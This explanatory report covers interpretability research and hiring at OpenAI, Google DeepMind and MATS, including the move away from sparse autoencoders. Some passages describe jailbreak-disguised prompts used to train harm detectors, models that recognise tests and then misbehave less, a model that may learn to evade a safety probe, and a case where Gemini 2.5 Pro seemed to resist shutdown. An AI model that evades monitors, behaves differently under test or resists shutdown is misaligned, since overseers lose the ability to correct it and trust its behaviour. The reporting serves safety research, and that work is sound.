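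OpenAI has meanwhile been hiring for a rival approach. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* to study chains of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. Monitoring that text requires no access to activations, and OpenAI already does it during its largest training runs. It has also brought in outside assessors, including Apollo, to examine its models.

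Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than reading its activations, and works as long as that reasoning is accurate and complete. Anthropic's team says it studies activations partly because the written reasoning may not be. Its experiments with the lens support that concern, since models' suspicion that a test was staged could appear in their activations but not in their output. If written reasoning becomes less reliable as models improve, OpenAI will have a strong reason to expand its interpretability team, but its job advertisements so far show little sign of expansion.

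## Google DeepMind: the 2025 turn away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 trying to improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It then tried them on a practical problem, found that a much simpler method worked better, and moved most of its effort to other research, though Anthropic still valued SAEs in 2026. Unlike Redwood, which left interpretability after similar disappointments, Google DeepMind kept its team and began advertising for people who could get safety tools running in its products.

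### Looking for a fair test

In 2024 the team mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but small improvements were easy to make and nobody knew how much they mattered. Researchers also could not check whether the features were correct, because nobody knows which concepts a model really uses. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he did not learn much in the first half of 2024.

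Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's results in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help expose a deceptive model, SAEs should already be useful for something. They looked for a task that had a clear measure of success, mattered to people outside interpretability and gave SAEs a good chance of outperforming other methods. They chose detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

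An ordinary linear probe may learn accidental patterns in its training data, like the word "tricks" in the bank-password request. A probe that can use only a few SAE features is less likely to do this, as long as the features represent real concepts such as violence or deceit. The team expected the ordinary probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones.

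### The experiment

The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a collection for safety testing, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. One was an instruction to act out the request as a character in a coming-of-age show. The researchers labeled these requests "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked, because the probe had to detect what the user wanted.

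They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that only asks how many words are in a request for help tricking an old man out of his bank password.

For the unfamiliar prompts, the researchers drew on other collections, including one of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. They also used two jailbreaks and two harmless alterations (such as asking the model to repeat a request in capital letters) that were absent from training. Where they had similar jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation (new prompts of the same kinds as in training) and 3,850 for the unfamiliar test.

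All the probes read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters that anyone can download. With x for the activations, f for the strengths of the SAE's features and x̂ for its reconstruction of x, the three kinds of probe compute these scores:

dense probe: w·x + c

sparse probe: v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + c

reconstruction probe: w·x̂ + c

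The dense probe is the ordinary linear probe, with weights w and offset c. The sparse probe puts weights v on only k features, with k between one and 50 in these experiments. The researchers chose the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts; a second selection method gave similar results. The reconstruction probe has little practical use, since anyone who has x̂ also has x, but it shows how much relevant information the SAE loses.

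### A clear win for the simple probe

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reconstruction scores in the table are the dense probe's scores minus the reported gaps.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
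| Dense probe | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Reconstruction probe, original SAE | about 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Reconstruction probe, fine-tuned SAE | about 0.998 | about 0.96 |
| Sparse probe, about 20 features | nearly perfect | clearly below the dense probe |
| Sparse probe, one feature | could not fit the training data | below the dense probe, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of unfamiliar prompts, the dense probe would rank about one wrongly, and the reconstruction probe about 49, or 40 after fine-tuning. The sparse probe closed most of the gap with five features, and with about 20 it ranked familiar prompts almost perfectly. But it generalized less well than the dense probe to unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

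The team had trained its SAEs on ordinary text and wondered whether they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. Fine-tuning them on the model's conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and several other changes made no clear difference.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The cleaning probably helped the dense probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time. Another group had found similar problems by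 looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

This was one task on one fairly small model, and the task suited linear probes very well. Nearly all requests from ordinary users are harmless, so even a detector with a high AUROC could raise many false alarms.

### Why the features may have failed

Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs did worse, but they suspect a mixture of causes. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, partly because it depends on the labeller's judgement, and in that case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may also have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, in which case a better one might help. Or it may have learned the accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

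One commenter thought the comparison between SAEs and linear probes was unfair. A linear probe with clean labels is close to ideal for finding a concept that people have already defined, whereas an SAE might find the concepts the model itself uses. If the model's concept of harm differed from the labellers' in a few cases, a feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would be marked wrong in those cases, even though it might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested predicting that behaviour instead, such as whether the model will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs help people understand models, but the original test was reasonable for a company that wants to block dangerous requests, because it needs the labellers' definition.

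### Other negative results and the decision

The team found its own results disheartening, but did not consider them reason enough to change direction. Other groups were also getting poor results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on a wide range of datasets and found that SAE probes rarely performed best, and that when they did, it was mostly because the labels were very unreliable. Farrell and colleagues had little success using SAEs to make models forget things, and Wu and colleagues had little success using them for steering. Apollo found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

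In a partial exception at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, because their SAE probe could pick up evidence from anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's group found that a more flexible ordinary probe could usually do as well. Most other successes the team knew of involved very simple concepts or rather contrived tasks.

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was, for the moment, giving lower priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone found a particularly promising direction or fixed some of the main flaws. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs and doubted that SAEs or their close relatives would transform interpretability any time soon,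 but they did not think that everyone else should stop working on them.

Google DeepMind kept funding SAEs that outside researchers could use, even though its own researchers mostly worked on other things. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for outside researchers studying Gemma 3, a newer open model. The set includes SAEs and skip-transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations at one point, as SAEs do.

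### A failure of SAEs or of interpretability?

Sam Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim, namely that classifiers handle unfamiliar examples better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. That claim could be false even if SAEs split activations perfectly into features people can understand. He therefore thought the results showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where he had seen little reason to expect it to help. He also complained that researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing practical tasks.

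Nanda replied that he had not changed his mind because of this experiment alone, and that people on his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. He said SAEs had failed at several practical tasks and had other flaws, and that their few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He would have been happy if SAEs had lost narrowly, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts.

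Marks accepted much of this but thought some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of the whole field. He argued that if a method that explains nothing, such as a linear probe used only as a classifier, beats an SAE, the task probably did not need interpretability. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind the experiment, mostly agreed. He said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had already moved towards evaluations and other uses of models' internals.

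The disagreement matters for hiring because the same researchers can try another method if only SAEs failed, but a company has less reason to employ interpretability specialists if simple methods can handle most practical tasks. Google DeepMind avoided that problem by defining its researchers' job more broadly, so that a useful probe counted as a success even if it didn't help anyone understand the model.

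### Jobs for engineers in 2025

Google DeepMind was recruiting for its whole AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which includes the interpretability researchers, in February 2025, shortly before the SAE results came out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The team planned to hire mainly engineers at first and expected a more even split between engineers and scientists later in the year. Engineers did not need a doctorate, and neither did scientists who could show comparable research skill.

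Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said that its biggest shortage by far was people. He guessed that a modest increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. But he thought that a sudden expansion of more than about 25 per cent could do harm. About ten members of the team also supervised outside researchers, partly through the MATS fellowship. Over a year they had mentored around 50 people, more than the team's estimated staff.

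Google DeepMind also advertised a job on a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, and was unusually frank about the job's drawbacks. At first the subteam would consist of the new hire and Conmy, who would run it day to day under Nanda. It would use models' internals to make Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, safer for the public. The new hire would spend about half their time on original research and half on putting existing methods into practice, though the company said the balance would vary a lot.

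One likely project was to build probes to detect people using a model for cyberattacks. Conmy had already worked on similar safeguards against less serious misuse. Much of the difficulty was getting access to activations inside the heavily optimised code that runs the models for customers. Later projects could reuse that work, but the job still needed someone who could write good code quickly in a very large system.

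The new hire would have much less freedom than a typical doctoral student. Conmy would usually have the final say on the subteam's direction, and the company advised people with unusual research ideas and a strong need for autonomy to look elsewhere. This was stricter than on the wider team, where most of Shah's researchers could choose their own projects if they convinced him of the value and found enough collaborators. The company also warned that the job involved tedious engineering and that researchers could not publish some details about Gemini.

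The subteam would try simple methods such as probes before complicated ones such as SAEs. If studying a model's internals worked no better than changing its prompt, the subteam should find another problem. A mathematician with strong engineering skills might have enjoyed this job, but it offered little to someone who wanted to develop a theory of features.

### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the whole interpretability team had adopted much the same approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains how the team chooses projects. Researchers start with a goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They then look for a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that would show progress towards that goal.

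The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one implying that the model was in a test and one implying that it was talking to a real user, and recorded the activations for each. They then subtracted the difference while the model worked. In simplified notation:

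h′ = h − α · (h_test − h_real)

Here h is the list of activations at some point in the model, and α sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better than this one subtraction. Google DeepMind's team admits that the subtracted pattern might include something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would partly cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

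The team had other reasons for changing course. Newer models show behaviour more worth investigating, such as apparent scheming. They also reason at length and use tools, and most interpretability methods work poorly on both. Larger SAEs still left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others may compensate, making it hard to tell what the first one did. Nanda had already given up much of his earlier hope. Introducing his September 2025 interview, Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

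Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks, after which they should find a task that shows they have learned something true and useful. If they cannot, they should usually try something else. This rule lets researchers abandon bad ideas quickly, but few new theories would be ready to test in that time. The team accepts that some kinds of research need longer, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do.

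Some of the resulting work does not examine model internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had seemed to resist being switched off. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of problems and to allow a shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is interpretability only in a loose sense. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and is not much concerned with what the team is called. The label affects job counts, though, because a post on an interpretability team may now involve mostly prompts, probes and experiments.

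### Production work and hiring in 2026

Shah and Farquhar say the safety team now focuses more on getting its research into Google's products. The interpretability researchers helped put probes into Gemini's safeguards against misuse. They also investigate suspicious behaviour, as in the shutdown case, and have tested AI agents that report how a training change has altered a model's behaviour.

The team believes its change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere, though this is hard to check. Arb Research's 2025 survey had a separate entry for pragmatic interpretability, so at least the name had caught on. But Redwood had reached similar conclusions by 2023, the team credits outside researchers with many of its ideas, and Anthropic went on using SAEs. The team probably sped up a change that was already under way.

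In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications for several roles across all the safety team's areas, including interpretability, but did not say how many people they wanted in each area. They think of everyone as a "member of technical staff", though some people lean towards research and others towards engineering.

Researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, but the company mostly cares how productive they are with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Candidates can use agents as much as they like in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. This could help a mathematician with good research judgement who writes code slowly. It may also raise the standard, since other candidates have the same help and the mathematician still has to notice when an agent has run the wrong experiment.

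Applicants send a CV and are encouraged to add a short note on why they would fit and why they want the job. Those who pass a short screening interview have about four more, and a very small number then meet individual teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

Google DeepMind still tries to hire excellent people and adapt the team to them, but says it has less room to do so because it has taken on more continuing responsibilities. Somebody has to maintain a safeguard once it is running in a product, which makes these jobs harder to cut but gives new researchers less freedom to pursue unrelated agendas. Some people elsewhere in the company's safety team do work on theory.

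One part of the plan could increase the need for interpretability. Safety staff currently rely heavily on models' written reasoning, and Farquhar and Shah want to prepare for models whose reasoning nobody can read. They mention extending interpretability methods to such models as one possible answer. If those models arrive soon, people who can work with activations will be much more valuable to the company than they are now.

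### Did the team shrink?

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published the size of its interpretability team. Eight people signed the March 2025 update, including Shah, who runs the wider team. That suggests about seven interpretability researchers, or a few more if some did not sign. The September 2025 list of safety organisations listed 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind, so perhaps a quarter of them worked on interpretability.

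The evidence suggests that the interpretability team grew slightly. The Applied Interpretability advertisement was for at least one new post. Conmy's publication list shows Engels and Chughtai among the first authors on a companion to the December 2025 statement, and neither had signed the March update. Heimersheim, who had worked on interpretability at Apollo, was at Google DeepMind by 2026. But Engels and Chughtai may have been outside collaborators, Heimersheim may be on another team, and there is no good record of who has left.

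The team most likely stayed the same size or grew by a few people. A large cut seems unlikely, because the company was still recruiting in this area more than a year after it turned away from SAEs. Conmy now calls the team Language Model Interpretability, so job-seekers who search for its old name might miss it.

### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025. Gao (2025) compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives only a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is actually doing and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

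He also thinks understanding stays useful for longer than tricks do. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Future AI may be very different from today's models, and he says many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work by testing explanations with causal scrubbing, as Redwood did, or with a successor to it. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures. He concludes that researchers should start with weaker measures and work up, though a sceptic could reasonably see the zero scores as a sign of how far they have to go.

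Gao's best evidence is a comparison with Redwood's 2022 explanation of how GPT-2-small fills in names. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation used over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it does so by training new models that are easier to interpret, whereas Redwood explained an existing model. Gao guesses that his group's techniques will extend to existing models. He hopes to build an understandable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use the lessons to attempt GPT-2.

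One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter could not see how Gao's work differed from pragmatic interpretability if he would accept explanations that were only more reliable than the alternatives. Another defended the ambitious approach because pragmatic tools may stop working when developers rely on them too much. If a company keeps adjusting a model until a probe stops flagging a problem, the model may just learn to evade the probe. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause. This commenter thought the research could make progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

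Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that basic research has already produced useful results. His examples include induction heads, components that help models continue repeated patterns. Their discovery led to better versions of a rival model design, though this improved AI's abilities and not its safety.

Critics also worry about what pragmatic standards will do to the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later forum post, argues that interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals, yet compete with methods that avoid it. On this view, the projects that survive will be those that beat a simple alternative, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the comments on Google DeepMind's statement. He thinks that choosing research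 for its expected impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from more modest steps.

Google DeepMind's team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, and says it would welcome a complicated method that proved useful on an important task. But it thinks most additional researchers would do more good with a pragmatic approach, and it hires accordingly. Someone who wants to spend years reverse-engineering a small model would probably have a better chance of being hired by a group like Gao's.

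## MATS: applicants, mentors and places on a research fellowship

Arthur Conmy was one of Neel Nanda's fellows at MATS and now works for him at Google DeepMind. Many people who want an interpretability job hope to get one the same way. MATS publishes unusually good records of its applicants, mentors and places, going back to 2023. They show that it cut its interpretability places by about a third between the winters of 2023-24 and 2024-25, while the programme as a whole grew.

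### How the fellowship works

MATS is an independent non-profit that has run since late 2021. Its name first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. A fellow (formerly "scholar") joins a mentor's stream and spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London. The mentor typically has a job elsewhere, for example at Anthropic or Redwood, and meets the fellow for at least an hour a week. A research manager at MATS helps the fellow plan the project and deal with obstacles.

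For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and another $8,000 a month for computing power. The stipend is less than a fifth of the lowest salary Anthropic advertises for a research engineer. Many fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS says that about 80 per cent of those who apply for an extension get one. A fellow can therefore spend more than a year in the programme before needing a permanent job.

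MATS first chooses the mentors and decides how many fellows each can have. The mentors then choose their fellows. The number of interpretability places therefore depends mainly on which mentors MATS accepts.

### Interpretability's share of the places

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that about a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. If the projects were of similar size, about 12 of the 60 fellows would have worked on mechanistic interpretability.

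By the following winter, 44 per cent of fellows, or about 28 out of 63, were doing interpretability research. Ten of them worked with Nanda.

MATS then planned to cut the share of interpretability fellows to 35 per cent in summer 2024. But that cohort was much bigger, at about 90 fellows according to MATS, so 35 per cent would have been about 32 fellows, slightly more than before. MATS does not seem to have published the share it reached.

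The number of MATS fellows with an interpretability mentor fell from 28 of 63 (44 per cent) in winter 2023-24 to 18 of 77 (23 per cent) in winter 2024-25. Keeping the share at 44 per cent would have required 34 places.

The best evidence for summer 2025 is the list of posters that MATS (2025) published after the final symposium. It includes 11 interpretability posters by 16 of the cohort's 98 fellows. Eight of the 16 worked with Nanda, so the track might have been half the size without him. Two more worked with Conmy, which means that two researchers from one company supervised most of the interpretability work.

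Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave the latest breakdown in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from about January 2026. He said that the current programme was roughly 26 per cent interpretability and 27 per cent evaluations. The interviewer had asked about mentors, so these may be shares of mentors rather than fellows. MATS does not seem to have published the size of that winter's cohort, but its count of alumni rose from 446 around the time of the interview to 527 a few months later, which suggests about 80 fellows.

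| Cohort | Fellows | Interpretability share | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 20% | 12 | Final projects, mechanistic interpretability only |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 44% | 28 | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% | 32 | MATS's plan |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 23% | 18 | Fellows, by their mentor's track |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 16% | 16 | Fellows named on posters |
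| Winter 2026 | about 80 | 26% | 21 | Kidd's estimate, for mentors or fellows |

These shares are not strictly comparable. Even within one cohort, the share depends on the method of counting. In winter 2023-24, interpretability made up 44 per cent of fellows' research but featured in 52 per cent of final presentations. The labels are also loose. One interpretability poster from summer 2025 described a search for biases in reward models (which score another model's answers during training) that used ordinary language models and did not require examining activations. MATS classified a project on whether models can learn to evade activation monitors as oversight and control. Interpretability's share probably fell from more than two fifths to between a sixth and a quarter, but the apparent rise between summer 2025 and winter 2026 could easily be due to how projects were counted.

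A later figure is unlikely, because MATS has since replaced its research tracks. Kidd explained that the new tracks are meant to reflect how people work and who suits the work, more than how the research might reduce risk. Most interpretability now belongs to a broad "empirical" track, along with evaluations and control. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks, none with interpretability in its name, though one large stream, run by Anthropic, includes "model internals" among its subjects.

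### Why MATS cut back

MATS had announced the change well in advance. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) said in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the programme would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. It also planned to support mentors in AI governance.

Their general principles for choosing mentors may explain this. They wanted to support varied research directions, so that the programme would still be useful if some of them failed. They also worried about accidentally distorting the field. MATS had about 60 fellows when they estimated the whole field at about 500 technical researchers, so a strong preference for one speciality could noticeably change what the next generation worked on. And they saw less point in helping mentors who could already recruit through universities or an employer. This last reason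 may apply more to interpretability than to most safety research, because interpretability has academic groups and large company teams.

The size of interpretability's old share of fellows supports them. In the September 2025 list of safety organisations, dedicated interpretability groups had about a fifth of the technical staff. The list has many flaws, but interpretability's share of fellows, at 44 per cent, was probably about twice its share of the jobs.

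For winter 2024-25, MATS recruited 12 advisers to rate would-be mentors from 1 to 10. Most advisers rated only people in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to add variety. In all, 87 people had applied to be mentors, and together they wanted 223 fellows. MATS gives the results by track:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
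|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

The interpretability track had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. At the average rate for all tracks, ten or eleven of the 24 applicants would have got in.

Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, though most of those six also worked on other things. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private to encourage honest ratings. After a commenter complained that statistics about the advisers did not let outsiders judge the process, MATS named ten of them, including Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris, who had led Redwood's move away from interpretability. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

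The effect of the ratings is hard to separate from the effect of the policy. MATS later wrote that it had "deliberately rebalanced" its research, which implies that it intended the result, but it has not published average ratings by track. The advisers may have thought interpretability was overcrowded, or a fashionable field may have attracted more would-be mentors with little experience.

MATS announced the plan in 2024, and the smaller cohort of interpretability fellows had nearly finished when Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, so those results cannot have prompted the plan. Some advisers, especially Nanda, may have known about the problems earlier, but MATS was already trying to reduce interpretability's share before it asked them for ratings.

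The cut is also weak evidence about demand from employers. MATS reduced its interpretability places mainly to balance its own programme, at a time when Anthropic was expanding its interpretability team. For an individual applicant, the effect was the same as a fall in demand, because there were fewer places in the speciality that had attracted the most interest from both applicants and prospective mentors.

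People across research areas have kept applying to be MATS mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor that cohort and 57 were accepted, but not how interpretability researchers fared.

### More applicants for each place

Applications have grown much faster than places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications from summer 2024 onwards. The two earlier totals come from MATS's reviews of those cohorts, in which it may have counted applicants differently.

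| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 15 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 8 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | 77 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | about 80 | 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 planned | 5 |

Between summer 2024 and summer 2026, applications to MATS rose by 87 per cent and places by about a third. Summer cohorts attract more applicants than winter ones, presumably because students are free then, so someone who could attend either may face slightly less competition in winter.

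Applicants also became better qualified between summer 2024 and winter 2026. Over those four cohorts, the share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent in MATS's table, although MATS's commentary describes a trend towards less formal education. The table gives only 8 per cent for summer 2026, but this looks like missing data, since the education levels for that cohort add up to 75 per cent.

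For summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time instead of leaving them to each stream. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), part of an unsigned selection analysis, tracks 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable, leaving 1,991, and graded the rest on research, technical and soft skills. Of these, 804 could then apply to particular streams. The streams invited 519 to a work test or an interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of those ranked, 126 got an offer (5.7 per cent of all applicants) and 63 went on a waiting list.

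The empirical track had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers. An acceptance rate for interpretability can't be calculated from these figures, because the track covers several specialities and people could apply to more than one track.

A rejection is also fairly weak evidence about someone's ability. In the same unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The whole application explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well they did afterwards. This is partly because MATS could check only the people it admitted, most of whom had done well on the test, so their scores varied too little to predict much. Applicants rejected for low scores might have struggled in the programme.

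Publication record was the most consistent predictor of mentors' ratings, and references from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants' chances of selection more than other references did. Applicants can improve both, though not quickly. Repeat applicants also did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they were more likely to pass the early stages.

### Nanda's separate competition

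Nanda selects his fellows through his own process, which runs alongside the main one. For the cohort that started in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up and a short summary. His ideal application would teach him something new by setting out a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it.

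About 32 people would go on to a paid online phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks, then work in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda would then choose about eight, mostly based on their performance in the sprint, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers. Each pair would get an hour and a half of his time a week.

He encourages applicants to use AI for both code and writing, as long as the result doesn't read like careless machine output. But in the main MATS application, applicants can be disqualified for using a language model for any of the writing, unless a particular test allows it.

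Nanda does not appear to have published how many people apply, so the acceptance rate for his stream is unknown. The only known selection rates are for people who reached the training phase. Ten of 30 continued in winter 2023-24, and about eight of 32 were to continue in the round for January 2026. A quarter is high for these programmes, but it excludes an unknown number of applicants who were eliminated earlier, at the research task.

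Of the people who did not continue with Nanda in summer 2025, five found other mentors at MATS, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Conmy, who runs his own stream on testing interpretability methods against simpler ones, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda cannot take.

Applicants can be accepted without much experience in interpretability. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little of it before. His four cohorts up to then included nine doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a doctoral student in physics. He did not list anyone as a mathematician, although some of the fellows may have studied mathematics.

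In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central selection, which allows a rare comparison between a research trial and a score based on a written application. Nine passed on the central score and 14 failed. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026), also unsigned, five of the nine who passed (56 per cent) and eight of the 14 who failed (57 per cent) were then ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19 per cent of all the empirical applicants who reached the final stage.

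MATS concluded that the score had correctly placed the 14 below its bar, but being below the bar does not show that they were worse researchers. A bigger problem with the comparison is that some of the rankings may have come from Nanda himself. He had already picked these people, so his rankings would not be independent evidence that they were good. The groups are also so small that the true rates could lie anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. Still, the result should encourage anyone whose CV understates their ability, because a good piece of research can outweigh a poor central score, at least with a mentor who is willing to read it.

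### Thousands of fellows and too few supervisors

MATS is not unusually selective for an AI safety research fellowship. Many such fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field. The figure comes from the reviewer's own then-unpublished research.

Anthropic does not seem to have published an acceptance rate for its own four-month fellowship in empirical research. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, apparently an unofficial copy of the company's call for applicants, lists mechanistic interpretability as one of seven areas. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) expected to take more than 200 people for remote projects in safety, policy and security in autumn 2025.

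*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the 2025 estimate of full-time staff in technical AI safety. If a quarter of the fellows worked on interpretability, as at MATS in early 2026, there would be 500 to 625 of them, compared with perhaps 100 to 200 full-time interpretability jobs at dedicated teams in 2025. A quarter may be too high for other programmes, some people complete two fellowships in a year, and others go back to a degree. But even half as many fellows would outnumber the existing jobs, most of which are already filled.

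A shortage of supervisors, as well as of money, limits how many fellows employers hire. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and found that even organisations with the money to pay more juniors had too few senior researchers to supervise them. The quality of the work suffers when a supervisor has too many people to look after, so employers look for candidates who need very little supervision. This rules out most people straight from a fellowship.

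Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, which may explain why 87 people nonetheless applied to supervise MATS fellows in a single winter, 24 of them in interpretability. Mentoring may take an hour or two a week for one season, and MATS's research managers do some of the work. The mentor can then stop, whereas an employer who hires the same fellow has to supervise them for years. Even so, 95 per cent of the mentors surveyed in winter 2023-24 said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

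Because a bad hire is so expensive, employers rely heavily on people they trust. Teichman found that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong recommendation from a respected colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship gives a mentor months to form an opinion of a candidate. Some employers thought three months was still too short to tell whether someone could work independently or just did well under close guidance. Others would have liked four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

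Employers also expect AI to reduce the need for junior people who mainly run experiments. Beginners tend to accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for good research judgement to rise. Forecasts like this deserve some caution. Teichman told a commenter that nobody had formally checked how well MATS's similar study from 2024 had held up, though he thought its broad picture was still sound.

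Senior people are therefore probably more valuable to interpretability than another batch of trainees, since someone who can supervise three juniors makes it possible to employ all three. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies research managers as especially hard to find and notes that they need not be outstanding researchers themselves. This is little help to new graduates, who need to gain experience under someone else before they can supervise others.

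### Where the alumni went

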